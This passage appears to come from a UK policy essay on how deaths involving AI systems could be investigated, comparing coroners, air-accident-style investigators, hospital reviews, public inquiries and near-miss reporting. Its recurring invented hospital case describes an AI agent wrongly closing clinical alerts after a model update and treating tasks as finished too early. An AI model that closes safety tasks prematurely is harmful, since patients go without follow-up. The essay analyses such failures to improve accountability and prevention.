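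The case for copying this model is that a permanent team learns from every incident and can protect what witnesses tell it. The difficulty is that a general AI investigator would have a wider scope than the AAIB, whose inspectors all know aircraft. It might have to deal with a hospital agent one month and a companion chatbot the next. It would also choose its own cases, so it could turn a family away. Its inspectors might be civil servants, as inspectors are under the 2024 Act, which would be awkward if the government had bought the AI system that failed.

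Getting evidence from abroad would be no easier. The call for evidence mentions that inspectors might need to compel a manufacturer to hand over vehicle data held outside the UK, and it includes a question to the public about how to do this.

### Reviews inside the hospital

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they review a death or complication to work out what to change. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI tools that clinicians use. Any staff member could start a review by recording the tool's input, its output and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators would then save the logs and identify the model version. A panel of clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists would classify the failure and assign each remedy to a named person, with a deadline.

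In one of their examples, a new patient asks her doctor to renew her prescription for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that people take weekly, but her pill bottle says daily. The AI tool recommends the daily dose, which could fatally damage her bone marrow. The review traces this to incomplete records and the tool's reliance on the label. The remedies include a pharmacist's review and ordinary code that checks how often the patient takes the drug, like the date check that was missing in the hospital case.

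No hospital has yet tested the proposal. Mui and colleagues produced their five examples by giving written cases to commercial AI models, so there were no real patients. Two clinicians agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped to write the proposal, so we can't tell whether an independent panel would agree.

Reviews like these could start within days, while the logs still exist, and they would catch errors that a nurse or pharmacist had corrected in time. But a hospital has no power over its suppliers. If the vendor keeps the logs, or nobody knows which version of the model was running, the proposal by Mui and colleagues would have the panel record the gap as a weakness for someone to fix. That might help the hospital negotiate when it renews the contract, but it would not explain the death. The panel would also have to be willing to criticise its own hospital's purchasing board,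 so the proposal makes it independent of the people who deal with vendors. The proposal does not cover patients' own use of consumer chatbots.

### A public inquiry

Ministers can set up a public inquiry when events have caused public concern. The chair can compel witnesses and documents, and the terms of reference can cover both manufacturers and the government. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, examined the companies that made and tested the cladding, the architects and builders, the landlord, the council and central government. Its final report is probably the fullest British account of how decisions in many organisations, some routine and some not, can lead to deaths.

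That report came out seven years after the fire, and the inquiry had no powers abroad. Several people who had worked for the French company that made the cladding panels refused to testify, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence for foreign proceedings. Google's objection in Leo Barber's case was similar, so a larger and more expensive inquiry would not have solved that coroner's main problem. Ministers would also be very unlikely to call an inquiry over one closed alert. A public inquiry makes more sense after a disaster, or after a run of deaths that regulators had failed to stop.

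### What organisations do when nobody makes them answer

The answer depends largely on whether companies would explain themselves voluntarily. Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged press reports that record an organisation's response to an incident. Richards and colleagues reviewed the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found only five official responses volunteered by the developer or deployer. None of the five contained enough technical detail for others to learn from.

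More often, a company had commented to a journalist or a regulator, and many of these comments blamed somebody else. When a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the tool themselves. The vendor in the hospital case could make a similar point about the trust's guidance to staff.

Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post, but when one of its AI products harmed another organisation, it launched a formal investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative. They found no responses from large developers in incidents where another business had deployed the developer's language model, which is also the developer's position in the hospital case.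 Companies engaged more seriously when an existing law gave someone the power to press them.

Some organisations may have investigated without telling anyone, but the findings still give good reason to doubt that the developer would join a hospital's review unless a contract or law required it. A legal duty to reply seems to work better, even without a penalty, since most PFD reports get at least one published reply.

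### Inquests and models run on different clocks

By the time a coroner criticises a particular model's behaviour, the company will often have replaced that model. Luca's inquest took place about 11 months after he died, and Leo Barber's ended nearly 22 months after his death. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT three months after Luca died.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the medicines and devices regulator set up to advise the government, found the same problem in regulation. It concluded that current approaches were "largely designed for products that are more static" (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*).

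The mismatch matters less if the finding concerns something that changes more slowly than the model. A newer model could have the same weakness that Luca found in ChatGPT's safeguard, because it also can't check what users say about themselves. OpenAI could test that in an afternoon and report the result. In the hospital case, nobody had checked whether the new model was quicker to treat tasks as finished, and the developer might release five more versions without checking. The BEA's report on flight 447 came out three years after Air France replaced its speed probes, but it was still useful because the training and the cockpit messages mattered too.

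Delay is most dangerous when the fault has not been fixed. A coroner can send an urgent PFD report early, but only after recognising the danger. The government expects that automated vehicle inspectors may be able to publish urgent safety information before their full report. This would be the more useful precedent for AI, because a developer can correct a model or its instructions much faster than a manufacturer can modify an aircraft.

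### One model, many hospitals

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 hospitals use the agent and each has 20,000 alerts a year. The new model wrongly closes three in every 1,000 alerts, or 6,000 a year across all the hospitals. If one in 500 of those closures leads to a death, 12 people die each year, four of them because of the update. Any one hospital would see such a death about once in eight years, and the average coroner area about once in six, so each coroner could reasonably treat it as an isolated mistake.

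An investigator with the vendor's records could look at all 100 hospitals together, which would take about a week to produce the 39,000 or so alerts needed to test one version of the model. The investigator could also compare the agent with the staff who did the work before it, whereas a coroner hears only about the patients the agent failed. If staff had missed five follow-ups in every 1,000, about 20 people a year would have died as a result, so the faulty agent would still be saving eight lives a year.

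The same concentration makes the remedy easier. If staff at a hundred hospitals have the same bad habit, each hospital has to retrain its own, but the vendor can add a date check for every customer at once. A new mistake in the correction would spread just as fast, so somebody should test it before it goes out.

Shared faults are not unique to AI. Airlines fly the same aircraft and hospitals buy the same infusion pumps, which is partly why aviation has its own investigators. AI extends the problem to services that used to depend on local staff, and it makes incidents harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether harm from one model across many deployments should count as one incident or many. For preventing deaths, it makes sense to investigate the shared fault once and record every death.

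### Near misses

Coroners can act only when someone has died. With the invented numbers, there would be about 500 wrongful closures for every death, and nearly all the closures that didn't kill anyone would be near misses or cause only minor harm. The first patient would die after a month on average, and by then investigators could have had hundreds of warnings.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. It also considers whether a regulator should run the reporting system. In American aviation, pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, not to the regulator that could take away their licences.

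Reporting every near miss could overwhelm whoever receives the reports. This is a strong objection to asking a coroner or a small team to read 6,000 of them, but a weaker one for a specialist body that can treat the closures as one pattern. Software could find many of these closures automatically by comparing the date in the alert with the date of the booked test.

### Who wants a national AI investigator?

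Most British proposals concern regulation or reporting, and few ask for a body like the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). In 2024 Shaffer Shane, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, suggested that the technology department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Witnesses might be as wary of such a regulator as of the police. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's approach. The committee notes that AISI relies on companies'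 voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that they will disclose incidents.

The clearest call for independent investigation is addressed to American states and the EU. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends that they require it for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and that EU rules did not require an outside investigation even though OpenAI had notified the authorities. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and checking that developers make the changes they promise.

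Support in health care is broader but less specific. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a summary of the National Commission's evidence, reports wide support for a central incident-reporting system. Many clinicians did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report problems with medicines and devices, already covers AI-enabled medical devices. HSSIB, England's health investigator, welcomed the Commission's final report and has begun investigating the use of ambient voice technology in hospitals (Taylor (2026), in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*). This software typically listens to consultations and drafts the notes. HSSIB did not need a new law to begin the investigation.

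Organised opposition to a national investigator is hard to find, probably because no British government has proposed one. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers had not settled the larger question of how far AI rules should go. The government has also not yet responded to the National Commission. The abandoned plan to abolish HSSIB suggests that a small investigator without enforcement powers can look like an easy saving.

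A single investigator for everything that contains AI would duplicate a lot of work. Transport and health care already have investigators who understand the setting, but they mostly lack people who can examine a model. A shared technical team could supply them. The 2024 Act sets a precedent by letting automated vehicle inspectors help the air, marine and rail branches. They can also assist anyone else, which could include a coroner, if that would reduce the risks from these vehicles. A new body would add most for consumer chatbots, where Ofcom regulates some services but no safety investigator exists.

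### The closed alert, investigated twice

In the hospital case, the specialist could be HSSIB, supported by such a team. The coroner and the specialist would start with the same closed alert but learn different things.

| Lesson | Coroner | Specialist body |
|---|---|---|
| Staff opened only the entries that the agent had marked as doubtful. | Would find this in the trust's guidance and raise it with the trust. | Would check whether other hospitals gave the same advice, and write to the national NHS bodies. |
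| The agent accepted a test seven weeks away for an alert that allowed one week. | Would find this in the woman's record and raise it with the vendor. | Would count similar closures everywhere, and ask the devices regulator to expect a date check in all such products. |
| The new model was quicker to treat tasks as finished. | Would probably learn of the update only if the vendor volunteered it. | Could run old alerts through both versions, and address the developer. |
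| The contract allowed updates without a fresh test. | Might find this if someone thought to ask for the contract. | Would recommend standard terms for every hospital. |
| Someone would probably have stopped the drug if the alert had stayed open. | Would have to decide whether the closure contributed to her death. | Might not ask, since the fault needs correcting either way. |

The family would care most about the question in the last row, and no specialist body is likely to answer it publicly. Only the specialist, though, would probably uncover the developer's part in the death. Sending the death to both is therefore better than sending it to one, even though it costs more and may delay the inquest. The coroner should tell the specialist as soon as it appears that software made or carried out a decision about the patient, because some logs may be kept for only 30 days.

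The coroner must also be able to use what the specialist finds, as coroners already can with the AAIB's reports but usually cannot with HSSIB's. If HSSIB's rule applied to deaths involving AI, the coroner would have to establish the technical facts again, with weaker powers and less expertise. Parliament could make the specialist's findings admissible while keeping the interviews secret. The question is still open for automated vehicles, because the 2024 Act leaves ministers to decide whether courts may see the inspectors' reports.
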